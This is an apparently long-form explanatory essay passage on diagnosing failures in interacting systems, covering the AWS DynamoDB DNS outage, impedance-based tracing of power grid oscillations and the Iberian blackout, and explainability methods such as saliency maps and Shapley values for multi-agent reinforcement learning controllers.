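To locate a fault is to know which part of the system is in trouble. To explain it is to know how it got that way. Engineers can sometimes choose a safe action with only the first. AWS's account gives the following times, with Howard's talk supplying the last entry in the first row:

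| Failure | Began | Located or detected | Effective action | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing addresses | 11:48 PM | 12:38 AM | 1:15 AM in part, 2:25 AM in full | After 5:38 AM |
| Lease backlog | 2:25 AM | Not stated | 4:14 AM | Not stated |
| False health-check failures | 5:30 AM | 6:52 AM | 9:36 AM | Not stated |

To restore the missing addresses, the engineers needed to know what correct entries looked like, but not why the old ones had vanished. According to Orosz, they saw that DynamoDB's main entry pointed to a deleted plan and that backup copies of other plans still existed. They stopped the automation to keep it from interfering, deleted the broken entry and created a new one that pointed to a backup. To do this, they had to know well how the entries fit together. The repair was slow partly because the team had never had to overwrite entries by hand, and many of its tools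 depended on a working enactor.

Switching off the automation in other regions was also safe without a full explanation. The existing entries stayed in place, and the main drawback was that AWS could not easily add capacity, which DynamoDB plans weeks or months ahead. Howard recommends building systems that people can freeze in this way, an option the operators at Three Mile Island did not have.

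The health checks were a harder case because switching off automatic failovers could leave broken machines in service. It was a good idea only if most of the machines that had failed their checks were healthy. The engineers needed to know that first, though they did not need to trace the problem back to the database. Finding this out may account for some of the two hours and 44 minutes between detection and action, but AWS doesn't say what happened in that time.

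Acting early also has risks. Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, argues that major outages often involve a manual intervention meant to fix a minor outage. People rarely make such changes, so they have less practice and worse tools for them. The server manager's engineers had reason to be cautious, even though restarting some hosts turned out to fix the problem.

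### Limits, tests and better explanations

In its summary, AWS promised mostly changes to the automation itself. It said it would fix the race condition, add protection against incorrect DNS plans, limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, and slow incoming work when a queue grows too long. It also said it would test how the server manager recovers.

The limits are attractive because they work even if nobody has diagnosed the problem. Suppose an application has 100 machines and needs 70 of them, and false alarms flag 50. Without a limit, it keeps only 50 and fails. With a limit of 20 removals, it keeps 80 and survives. But if the 50 flagged machines really are broken, the same limit leaves 30 of them in service, and more than a third of requests go to a broken machine. Operators who set a limit are therefore assuming that when this many machines are flagged,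 the alarms are usually false.

In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025), Hochstein accepts that the limit may be a good idea but points out that adding another automatic rule makes the automation more complex, and so may create new ways to fail. He also wants AWS to invest in switches that engineers can use in an emergency, and in the expertise to know when to use them.

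Testing suits the server manager better than the enactors. Engineers can create a large backlog and see whether the manager recovers. The enactors' race depended on such unusual timing that, Howard says, a test might run a million times without producing it. Formal modeling is more promising, if engineers keep the model up to date with the code. Orosz's article mentions a plan to use formal methods even for systems like DynamoDB's DNS automation. More recently, in *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) announced an AWS technique that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find one-in-a-million software bugs.

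None of the remedies in the summary would make the next outage easier to diagnose. Hochstein praises Howard's talk but similarly criticizes it for drawing no lessons about designing systems that responders can diagnose. That criticism is slightly unfair, since Howard does urge engineers to choose names and write logs with a tired human reader in mind.

Better explanations could at most have saved the 50 minutes it took to locate the DNS fault, plus some of the time spent on the repair and on the later failures. Fifty minutes is about 6 percent of the outage, but locating the fault sooner might have shortened the outage by more than that. Leases kept expiring while DynamoDB was down, so an earlier repair would have left fewer to renew, perhaps few enough for the server manager to handle. AWS has not published the numbers needed to check this.

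An explanation would have saved that time only if operators had noticed it among hundreds of alarms, one of which already pointed to the cause. A message that an enactor had just deleted the active plan would have been far more useful than a reason for every routine update. But the software can identify such a deletion only by comparing what one enactor deleted with what another had just applied.

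AWS needed a full explanation of the race before it could turn the automation back on. Engineers compared the formal model with the code that had been running, with help from an AI assistant that had also searched the logs. They confirmed that their fix removed the race. AWS deployed the fix to the first region on October 24 and had the automation running everywhere again by October 28.

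## Grid oscillations traced without opening the controllers

Amazon's engineers could read all the code behind their outage, but engineers who investigate power grid oscillations usually see much less. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, and manufacturers treat the inverters' control software as a trade secret. Engineers can still work out which devices are driving an oscillation by measuring how each one responds at its terminals, the points where it connects to the grid. This is the strongest evidence that an interaction failure can be diagnosed without explaining how any controller works internally. The inverters in the studies and the blackout below ran conventional control software, not AI.

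A traditional generator is a heavy rotating machine, so physics largely determines how it responds to a disturbance. An inverter's response depends on its software, which differs between manufacturers. As Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Participation Analysis in Impedance Models*, manufacturers prefer to give grid operators a black-box model, a compiled file that they can run in a simulator but cannot read. Simulations with these files can show that a grid will oscillate, but they are slow and don't show why.

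### What engineers can measure from outside

An engineer can add a small voltage ripple at a device's terminals and record the resulting ripple in its current. The current ripple divided by the voltage ripple is the device's *admittance*, and the voltage ripple divided by the current ripple is its *impedance*. Both depend on frequency, so the engineer repeats the test at many frequencies or uses one signal that contains them all. The result includes timing as well as size, since the current may lag or lead the voltage.

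An engineer who knows a device's admittance can predict how it will respond to any small disturbance without knowing why it responds that way. Similarly, someone could have found the gain of 1.2 in the earlier two-controller example by nudging the voltage and measuring the correction.

### A line and a device that are stable apart

Suppose a power line feeds one device. In scaled units, the line has resistance *R* and an inductance of 1, which opposes changes in current. Its impedance to a signal proportional to e^(*st*) is *R* + *s*. The signal grows if the real part of *s* is positive and dies out if the real part is negative. The imaginary part sets how fast the signal oscillates.

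The device has admittance *s* − 0.3. The *s* term means it draws extra current while the voltage is rising, as a capacitor does. The −0.3 term means it draws less current when the voltage is higher. Equipment that consumes constant power also does this, because power is voltage times current.

The line and the device are each stable when connected to an ideal voltage source, which holds its voltage fixed whatever the current. The line's resistance damps any disturbance in its current, and the device's current follows the fixed voltage.

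When the line feeds the device, a ripple *v* at the device draws a current of (*s* − 0.3)*v*. That current changes the voltage drop along the line by (*R* + *s*)(*s* − 0.3)*v*. The voltage at the far end doesn't move, so the two changes have to cancel, which gives 1 + (*R* + *s*)(*s* − 0.3) = 0. Multiplied out, this is:

*s*² + (*R* − 0.3)*s* + (1 − 0.3*R*) = 0

| Line resistance *R* | Roots | Each swing compared with the last |
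|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.98i | About 1.9 times as large |
| 0.5 | −0.1 ± 0.92i | About half as large |

The device is the same in both rows, and in both its manufacturer could truthfully explain that it cut its current because the voltage rose. The swings die out only if *R* is above 0.3, so that the line takes energy out of them faster than the device puts it in. Above about 3.3, however, the voltage runs away without oscillating. An engineer can predict all this from the line's impedance and the device's admittance, without knowing anything about the software.

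### How much each device contributes

An engineer needs to know which of a real grid's many devices matter for a particular oscillation. Zhu, Gu and colleagues developed what they call a grey-box method to identify them.

It begins with the *whole-system admittance*. Imagine adding a small voltage in series with each device in turn and recording the change in current at every device. The whole-system admittance is the table of results. Nobody has to run this test on a live grid, because engineers can calculate the table from the impedances of the devices, *Z*, and the admittance of the network, *Y*net:

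*Ŷ* = (*I* + *Y*net *Z*)⁻¹ *Y*net

Here *I* is the identity matrix. A grid has *modes*, patterns of oscillation each with its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. Each mode corresponds to a value λ, like the roots in the table above. All entries of *Ŷ* share the same modes, but a mode's peak is taller at some devices than at others.

For one device, the relevant entry is 1/*H*, where *H* is the device's impedance plus the impedance of the rest of the grid as seen from that device. A mode is a value λ at which *H*(λ) = 0, because a current can then keep circulating with nothing driving it. Suppose someone changes the device's impedance by a small amount Δ*Z*. At the old λ, the sum is now Δ*Z* instead of zero, so the mode has to shift by an amount Δλ that cancels the difference:

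*H*′(λ)Δλ + Δ*Z* = 0, so Δλ = −Δ*Z* / *H*′(λ)

Near the mode, the admittance 1/*H* is approximately 1/*H*′(λ) divided by (*s* − λ). The number 1/*H*′(λ) is the residue, which engineers can estimate by fitting a curve to the peak. The *impedance participation factor* is the residue with a minus sign. An engineer can therefore tell from the size of a peak in the admittance how far the mode will move if that device changes. In a three-phase grid, each impedance is a two-by-two matrix, so the calculation adds up four products instead of one, but the argument is the same.

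In the line-and-device example with *R* = 0.1, the residue is about 0.5 + 0.1i. Adding 0.1 of resistance should therefore lower the real part of λ from 0.10 to 0.05. Solving the quadratic with *R* = 0.2 gives the same answer.

In a loop with only two parts, both have the same participation factor, because extra resistance has the same effect in the device as in the line. So engineers can't use participation factors to determine which part is at fault, and they still have to decide which one is easier to change.

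### Tracing to a device, a state or a parameter

The method can trace an oscillation to three depths, the shallowest of which is the device. Engineers first calculate the furthest that a small percentage change in each device's impedance could move the mode. Because this is an upper limit, it is more reliable for ruling devices out than for implicating them. Engineers then use the same data to calculate what would happen if the device grew or shrank as a whole, as when part of a wind farm disconnects. The result shows whether more of the same equipment would calm the oscillation or make it worse.

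Engineers can also trace the mode to a state inside the device, such as a quantity that one control loop regulates, or to a parameter, such as an adjustable gain. To do this, they need to know how much the device's impedance changes with each parameter. Multiplying that by the participation factor gives the parameter's effect on the mode.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with 68 connection points, based on the grids of New England and New York. They added six wind farms and replaced one generator with a grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. They then deliberately mistuned three of the inverters. One of the ordinary generators was already poorly damped, so its swings died out slowly.

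| Mode | Main devices found | Change that the method suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generator 11 | Raise a feedback gain in its voltage regulator |
| 2 | Grid-forming inverter 15 | Lower its response to frequency |
| 3 | Wind farms 28 and 29 | Speed up their current control |

The third mode was the hardest to interpret because generator 9 also had a large participation factor. But a larger generator 9 would have damped the oscillation, while larger wind farms would have made it worse. Wind farm 29 contributed more than wind farm 28, as expected, because its current control was 56 percent below the proper setting, compared with 40 percent for wind farm 28.

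With all the suggested changes made, the simulated grid was much more stable after two sudden changes in load. Changing inverter 15 in the opposite direction made the grid unstable, and testing both directions makes the result more convincing. But the researchers had planted most of the faults, and they calculated the impedances from detailed models of every device, whereas field measurements take longer and contain noise.

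### Estimated models of black-box inverters

Javaid, Covarrubias Maureira and colleagues, in *Spatial Characterization of Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Black-Box IBR Models*, tested whether estimated models are good enough. (An IBR is an inverter-based resource, such as a solar farm. Sub-synchronous oscillations are slower than the grid's normal 50 or 60 cycles per second.)

The researchers first used a simulated grid with 11 connection points, four inverters and a poorly damped oscillation at about 6.4 cycles per second (Hz), mostly at inverters 1 and 2. They connected each inverter separately to an ideal voltage source, added a single signal containing frequencies from 0.1 to 100 Hz, and fitted a model to the resulting current. When they combined the four fitted models with the network, the oscillations and each inverter's contribution closely matched those from the detailed models.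 The combined model also correctly ranked the places where the voltage swung most.

They then applied the method to a grid with 39 connection points and ten inverters, in four arrangements. In one arrangement, the inverter at point 30 contributed most to a 9.3 Hz oscillation, but the voltage swung most at points 2 and 3. An operator who looked for the cause where the swings were largest would have examined the wrong equipment, however well its behavior was explained. This is a good reason to use a system-level calculation.

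The comparison with detailed models covers only the smaller grid. Javaid and colleagues say the maps should remain largely valid if errors in the estimates are small enough, but they leave the question of how small to future work. They also assume that the operator knows the network and the conventional generators, which is more realistic than assuming access to inverter software.

### Where the internals matter again

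Measurements at the terminals can show that wind farms 28 and 29 need retuning, but not which setting to change. Speeding up the current control damped the third mode, but speeding up the phase-locked loop, which tracks the grid's timing, made it worse. An operator who asked the owner for a "faster" controller could have got either change. Choosing correctly requires knowing how each setting affects the impedance, and usually only the manufacturer knows that.

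The manufacturer could keep the design secret and publish only a table showing how the impedance changes with each setting. Zhu, Gu and colleagues say this allows engineers to trace causes inside a device as effectively as a fully open model would. An operator without the table could still reduce a wind farm's output or disconnect part of the farm.

The grey-box method still depends on information about individual controllers. It needs an impedance for every relevant device, which is a measurement of what the controller does rather than an explanation of it. The network model shows how the devices affect one another, and a computer works out the combined effect. The method therefore meets versions of all three requirements for diagnosing an interaction failure. Its heaviest calculations take about as much computing as the power-flow calculations operators already run routinely, so the obstacle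 is probably collecting up-to-date impedances for every device rather than calculation time.

### Small ripples and changing conditions

An impedance describes the response to small disturbances. A data center that disconnects from the grid after three voltage dips, as many did in Virginia, would respond normally to a small test ripple, so the measurement would not reveal that it counts dips. A plant that disconnects when the voltage is 10 percent too high looks the same near normal voltage as one that stays connected. Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend simulating large disturbances separately. They also note that engineers can handle a large change in a continuous setting by repeating the calculation in small steps, but not a change in a setting that involves discrete choices or logic.

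A measurement can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Suppose the device in the line-and-device example has admittance *s* − 0.3 at normal voltage but *s* − 0.6 at a slightly higher voltage. With *R* = 0.5, the real part of the roots is −0.1 at normal voltage and +0.05 at the higher voltage. An engineer who measured the device only at normal voltage would call the combination safe and miss the instability at the higher voltage.

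An outdated network model causes the same kind of mistake. If the records give *R* as 0.5 but it is really 0.1, even a perfect measurement of the device leads to the wrong answer. Grid operators usually know their lines well, but they switch lines in and out during the day, and each change can alter the modes.

### The oscillations before the Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m., half an hour after the grid began to oscillate. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel found no single cause. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes its findings on the two main oscillations:

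| | 12:03 to 12:08 p.m. | 12:19 to 12:22 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.63 Hz | 0.2 Hz |
| Area | Mainly Spain and Portugal | Much of continental Europe |
| Type | Forced by power converters | Familiar mode in which large regions swing against each other |

In a forced oscillation, a source drives the grid at the source's own frequency, while a natural mode is a property of the whole grid. The panel traced the first oscillation to converter-driven instability in one area of southern Spain. Converters are the class of equipment that includes inverters.

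Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, describes its response to the oscillations in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Its control center had software for detecting oscillations, fed by phasor measurement units, sensors that take precisely synchronized readings across the grid. During the first oscillation, voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network swung by up to 30 kV. The operators responded with measures they had prepared in advance, reconnecting transmission lines, cutting exports to France by 800 MW, and setting the direct-current link with France to carry constant power. When the second oscillation began, they reconnected more lines and cut exports further.

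They could do all this without knowing where the oscillation came from. Red Eléctrica reports tracing it in a later analysis, which found large swings at a solar plant in the province of Badajoz that was generating about 250 MW, but not at other plants nearby. The grid at the plant's connection point was strong enough and its voltage was acceptable, so Red Eléctrica concluded that the plant's internal controls had probably malfunctioned, and left the owner to explain how. It withheld the plant's name for confidentiality, according to Catalan News' *Spain's grid cites origin of blackout on large tension oscillations* (2025).

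So Red Eléctrica traced the problem to a device from outside, but needed the owner to explain what had happened inside it. The grey-box method also needs help at this step. If the plant did malfunction by itself, the first oscillation wasn't an interaction failure, and the operators would have needed an explanation of that one controller.

Experts disagree about what caused the first oscillation. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, also attributes it to faulty controls at one solar plant. Kritzinger (2026), in *Modern system, modern rules*, reads the panel's report differently. She describes a feedback loop among several electronic devices, none of which had to malfunction, and says the panel had not fully resolved which devices were interacting. A badly tuned plant or an unlucky combination of well-tuned ones could produce converter-driven instability, so classifying the oscillation that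 way doesn't settle the disagreement.

Red Eléctrica's evidence favors the single plant but is weaker than a participation analysis, because a device can swing strongly without being the main cause. The location of the largest swings can also suggest a different source. In *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, Maio noted from the panel's earlier factual report that voltage swung most around the Almaraz and Puebla de Guzmán substations, and suggested testing the generators connected there, such as the Almaraz nuclear plant. *A Data-Driven Forced Oscillation Locating Method for Power Systems with Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) points out that forced oscillations are also hard to trace when their frequency is close to one of the grid's natural modes.

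It is unclear how much the operators' measures helped end the first oscillation. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that damping of the 0.63 Hz oscillation rose from near zero to about 6 percent around 12:08, and says the reconnected lines helped. Red Eléctrica also calls its measures effective, but writes that the oscillation stopped once the plant stabilized it. If the plant was forcing the oscillation, some of the apparent improvement in damping may just reflect the plant settling down.

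The grey-box method might have identified the plant in advance if the plant's settings made it unstable on that part of the grid. The method would probably have missed a malfunction that began that morning, because the earlier measurements would have been taken while the plant was working normally.

### How the remedy raised the voltage

The measures against the oscillations raised the voltage. Reconnecting lines and reducing the power flow both contributed, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which pushes voltage up. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down. Bialek concludes that people had overlooked how oscillations and voltage control interact.

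The operators on duty understood at least part of this. As the voltage rose after 12:22, they began switching reactors back on by hand. Only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing by the panel. The operators also asked for a gas plant in the south to start up and help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

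Voltage then rose quickly, and plants began to disconnect to avoid damage. Many had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect, much as the later disconnections did in Virginia in 2026. According to Power Magazine, the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts in roughly 78 seconds. The panel concluded that the oscillations did not directly cause the blackout, although the response to them helped create the conditions for it.

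The operators might have avoided some of the voltage rise if they had known the source of the first oscillation. Disconnecting one 250 MW plant would have been a much smaller intervention than cutting exports to France by a total of 1,300 MW. This is speculative, because the second oscillation might have required similar measures anyway. But Red Eléctrica found signs of the 0.6 Hz oscillation just before the second one began, so disconnecting the plant might have prevented both. The panel's recommendations include more phasor measurement units to detect and locate oscillations in real time.

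A participation analysis would not have predicted the cascade of disconnections, which depended on voltage thresholds. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, propose a method for predicting such cascades. For each possible event, such as the loss of a plant, they calculate the voltage at every protective relay (the device that disconnects equipment) and check whether any relay would trip before voltage controls could respond. The relays often measure voltage inside a plant or behind a transformer, where grid operators may have no readings. When a transformer near Granada disconnected and started the cascade, the transmission voltage was 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV.

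In simulations, including one of a 2,000-point grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, Albustami and Taha's method flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relays' time window. But it needs the relays' settings, or at least limits on them. If it has too little data about a plant, it marks the plant's safety as undetermined. A relay's threshold is part of its rule, and operators can't discover it from small ripples, so the method relies on the kind of disclosure that the grey-box method mostly avoids.

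### Measuring a learned controller

A measurement at the terminals doesn't depend on how the software was written, so engineers could test an inverter run by a neural network in the same way. Nobody appears to have tried the grey-box method on learned controllers. It should work best on those that adjust power or voltage smoothly in response to conditions at their own terminals.

A learned controller that reads measurements from across the grid can respond to a distant voltage, which creates a connection between devices that isn't in the grid model. Engineers could add such connections if they knew about them, but they would need to test the controller's response to each input. That response may also change sharply between nearby conditions, so each test result would be valid over a smaller range. If the controller keeps learning after installation, the results could go out of date even when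 the grid hasn't changed.

The learned controller that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained is a poor fit for another reason. It chooses how to connect equipment at substations, and a small ripple in its inputs usually doesn't change its choice, though a slightly larger one may. It has no impedance to measure, so engineers would have to test it with simulated events, as they do with other logic.

Tracing an oscillation to a parameter would be harder too. The gain of a conventional voltage regulator has a known purpose, and an engineer can raise it. A neural network may have thousands of weights, and a participation factor for each would be mathematically correct but give an engineer little idea of what to adjust. Retraining the network or limiting its output would be more practical. Engineers could then measure it again and recalculate the modes without knowing what the individual weights do.

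## Saliency maps and joint explanations for learned controllers that act together

Engineers can trace an oscillation by measuring each device from outside, without explaining its decisions. Researchers who work on learned controllers usually try to explain the decisions, at first for one controller at a time and more recently for several together.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its developers define. Its learned rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), for example, puts one agent at each junction of a simulated 3 × 3 street grid. At each step, every agent chooses one of eight combinations of green lights, based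 on nearby traffic and the state of its own and its neighbors' signals. All nine learn from one shared reward, the sum of the rewards at every junction. A green light at one junction sends cars to the next, so each agent's actions affect the traffic its neighbors have to handle.

### What a saliency map measures

Suppose a policy turns inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on into an output *f*(*x*), such as its score for an action. *Gradient saliency* measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly:

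*S*ᵢ = |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|

*Perturbation saliency* replaces an input with a neutral or blurred value, which gives a new set of inputs *x*′, and measures the change in the output:

*S*ᵢ = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|

Saliency maps have many variants. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe a popular one for agents that play video games. It blurs a small patch of the screen *I* to produce *I*′, then computes ½‖π(*I*) − π(*I*′)‖², where π(*I*) is the list of the network's scores for every action on screen *I*. The result is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores.

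The two controllers that each subtract 1.2*x* from a shared voltage, whose deviation is *x*, both compute *f*(*x*) = 1.2*x*, so the gradient for each is 1.2. Replacing a deviation of 1 with 0 lowers the output from 1.2 to 0, so perturbation also gives 1.2. The saliency map is therefore the same whether a controller runs alone, which is safe, or beside the other, which makes the voltage swing further at every step.

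The map leaves out what the controller's action does to the other controller's input. If controller A subtracts an extra 0.1, the next deviation is 0.1 lower, so controller B then subtracts 0.12 less. By the chain rule:

∂(B's next action)/∂(A's action) = 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2

B's saliency map gives the 1.2. The −1 describes the voltage, and nobody can derive it from either controller's policy. It would be 0 if the two controllers acted on separate lines.

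A saliency map can show some connections between agents. On the nine-junction grid, it could show that one signal responded to the color of its neighbor's light, because that color is one of the signal's inputs. But an operator would still need a model of the roads to know how many cars the signal then sent back to the neighbor.

### How reliable saliency is for a single agent

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behavior that relied on saliency maps. Only 3 of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

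The researchers then tested some plausible claims. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall. One agent's map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the tunnel's saliency changed with its position. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often highly salient. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees but hardly changed the score's saliency, so an operator with only the map could not have told a mild problem from a serious one.

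Part of the difficulty is that perturbation creates inputs the environment would never produce, and a network's output on such inputs may mean little. The same could happen on a power grid, where setting one line's measured flow to zero and leaving every other reading alone would violate conservation of energy.

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on four Atari games. They first scrambled the network's learned weights one layer at a time, beginning with the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same can't explain what the agent learned. Maps from the blurring method described above depended surprisingly little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Measuring the effect on only the chosen action, instead of on all actions, largely fixed this.

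They also hid the whole screen and uncovered it in each map's order of importance, to see how quickly the agent's original output returned. No method did well on every version of this test. In one version, maps made of random numbers scored slightly higher than all the methods on two of the four games. The margins were tiny (0.40 against 0.38 on one game), so this is evidence that the methods did about as well as chance there. Changing how two of the methods hid pixels improved their scores on that version, but the changed methods did about as badly as random maps on another.

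Later work has used these methods more carefully, but doubts about their reliability remain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes inputs' influence on an agent's behavior, its outcomes and its predictions, which earlier maps could confuse. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency more systematically to study how agents' attention develops. *STACHE* (2025), however, warns that saliency maps can be unreliable, citing Atrey and colleagues. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes SHAP, a widely used method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, as useful but potentially noisy.

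These problems may be milder in infrastructure, where a controller often takes a few dozen named measurements as input, so no one has to guess what a bright patch of pixels represents. But even a perfectly accurate map would still show 1.2 for each of the two controllers.

### Following an action into the future

One remedy is to simulate what happens after the action, as *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) does for a single simulated traffic signal. The method draws 100 actions from the policy in the current situation and simulates the result of each distinct one. It repeats this from every resulting situation until it has a tree three steps deep. The display then compares the agent's most likely path with the most plausible alternative and advises the operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

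In their test, a stationary car blocked a lane for ten minutes, just beyond the range of the sensors. A SHAP map could not reveal the growing queue, because the queue was not among the agent's inputs. The advice based on the tree was to intervene at one decision during the blockage and to trust the agent at another. The test illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence that it works. The advice to intervene came only ten seconds after the blockage began, so it might have been the same on a clear road. A real operator's simulator would also include the stopped car only if someone had reported it.

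Lookahead also depends on the simulator in the two-controller example. It shows the growing swings only if the simulator includes both controllers. If the simulator includes only the controller the operator asked about, the deviation appears to die out, and the operator would wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

### Dividing the result among agents

Other methods start from the team. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides a team's result among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the result that a group *S* achieves. An agent's Shapley value is the average change it makes on joining, over every order in which *n* agents could join:

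φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* that does not include agent *i*. For the two controllers, *v* is how much they have reduced the size of the deviation after three steps.

| Controllers running | Deviation after three steps | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| One | −0.008 | 0.992 |
| Both | −2.744 | −1.744 |

The first controller to join improves the result by 0.992. The second changes it from 0.992 to −1.744, a change of −2.736. Each controller's average is therefore −0.872. Equal blame is reasonable, but two controllers that each did 0.872 of harm independently would get the same scores. The operator should switch off both in that case, but only one here. The operator can tell the two cases apart from the table, but not from the averages.

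Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, estimated Shapley values for agents in simulated games. They drew random groups of agents, simulated an episode with and without the agent in question, and averaged the differences. An exact calculation would need the result for every possible group, or about a million groups for 20 agents. With 1,000 samples for each of five agents, the estimate took about ten hours on a desktop processor. The method requires a simulator and every agent's policy, but not an understanding of how any policy works.

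In a game where three equally fast predators chased a prey, the estimates were within 5 percent of the exact values on average. In another game, where six agents harvested apples, one agent's value was close to zero. The team's reward stayed at around 450 when that agent was removed, so the method had correctly identified it as idle.

The values are averages over many episodes, though. Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain a single episode or action, which is what an operator usually needs during an incident. (The two-controller calculation covers a single run only because nothing in that example is random.)

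A deeper objection is that Shapley values assume that parts can be removed one at a time. A simulated agent removed from the team is still in the game and has to do something. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes for its behavior: doing nothing, acting at random and copying another agent's actions. In the apple game, the Shapley values computed with the first two differed by 73.1 reward units on average, a large gap given that the whole team earned about 450. The researchers preferred doing nothing because random agents disrupted the game for the other agents.

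In infrastructure, even "doing nothing" is ambiguous. A traffic signal without its controller could hold its last color, flash yellow or follow a fixed timetable, and each option would give a different value. The two voltage controllers are identical, so if the substitute for one copied the other, "removing" a controller would change nothing and the calculation would miss the remedy.

The objection matters less if the operator is considering switching a controller off. The right substitute is then whatever the equipment does with its controller off, and the operator can simulate that case without averaging over the others.

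### Summaries of what a team does

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents an algorithm that summarizes a team's behavior as a graph, using records of what each agent did. The algorithm goes through each agent's completed tasks in order. It creates one point per task, labels the point with the agents that took part, and draws an arrow from each task to the next one the same agent completed. It then deletes arrows that other arrows already imply. Boggess, Kraus and Feng's earlier method, in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), was for teams under central control.

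Suppose robot 1 clears a doorway, robot 2 puts out a fire, and the two then lift a beam together. The diagram has arrows from the doorway and fire tasks to the beam task, but none between the doorway and fire tasks, because neither robot's record shows which happened first. Building the diagram doesn't require a model of the environment, but predicting what the team might do next requires simulated episodes.

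Their first user study is unusually relevant because it compared a joint explanation with separate ones. Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered questions about teams of simulated robots, such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the joint summary and 3.1 with a separate graph for each agent, shown side by side. The difference was statistically significant, and response times were similar.

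Separate graphs for each robot can mislead even when each graph is correct. Suppose robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right in 40 percent of runs, they do the reverse in another 40 percent, and both go left in the other 20 percent. Each robot goes left in 60 percent of runs, so both graphs would highlight "left", even though the robots both go left in only 20 percent of runs.

The result doesn't show that combining the agents itself helped, because the joint summary was also much more compact and came with a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules that fitted the questions well. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine agents and seven tasks, a joint diagram had 8 points, while the separate graphs had 534 in total. The participants were also describing teams that worked, not diagnosing why one had failed.

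Boggess and colleagues also generate answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. For a "when" question, an algorithm compares the situations in which the agents complete the task with other situations and finds the shortest logical condition that separates them. If the order of two tasks is unclear from the records, the answer is that one "may" be needed for the other. In a study with 21 participants, these answers improved predictions by more than two standard deviations for all three kinds of question, compared with answers worked out separately for each agent and then merged.

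The word "may" correctly marks uncertainty, but an answer can contain little else. In the largest warehouse setting, with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions for "when" questions were uncertain. The Amazon outage depended on exactly when one program wrote an old plan and another deleted it, and a summary of this kind might not have shown that order. An engineer could still have taken the missing arrow as a hint to check the timing.

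The diagram is harder to apply to voltage control, because a controller that adjusts its output continuously never completes a task. Engineers would have to define events for the diagram, such as a device reaching its limit.

### Tracing one action through the other agents

After a failure, an investigator may want to know how the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently at one moment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) calculates this change and splits it into the part that passes through the later actions of all the agents and the part that passes through the state of the environment.

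In the two-controller example, the deviation went from 1 to −1.4 to 1.96. If controller A had made no correction at step 0, the deviation would have gone from 1 to −0.2 to 0.28. The total effect of removing that correction is therefore 0.28 − 1.96 = −1.68 at step 2.

To find the part that passes through the agents, keep the actual deviation of −1.4 at step 1, but give both controllers the corrections they would have made at −0.2. Each then adds 0.24 instead of 1.68, and the result is −1.4 + 0.24 + 0.24 = −0.92. That is 2.88 below the actual 1.96. The remaining +1.2 is the correction that A never subtracted:

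−2.88 + 1.2 = −1.68

The method then uses Shapley values to divide the −2.88 between the agents, giving −1.44 for each. Half of the reaction to A's correction therefore came from B, a connection that neither saliency map contains. The method also avoids part of the objection about removing agents, because it keeps B in the system and compares B's actual later actions with the ones B would have taken otherwise.

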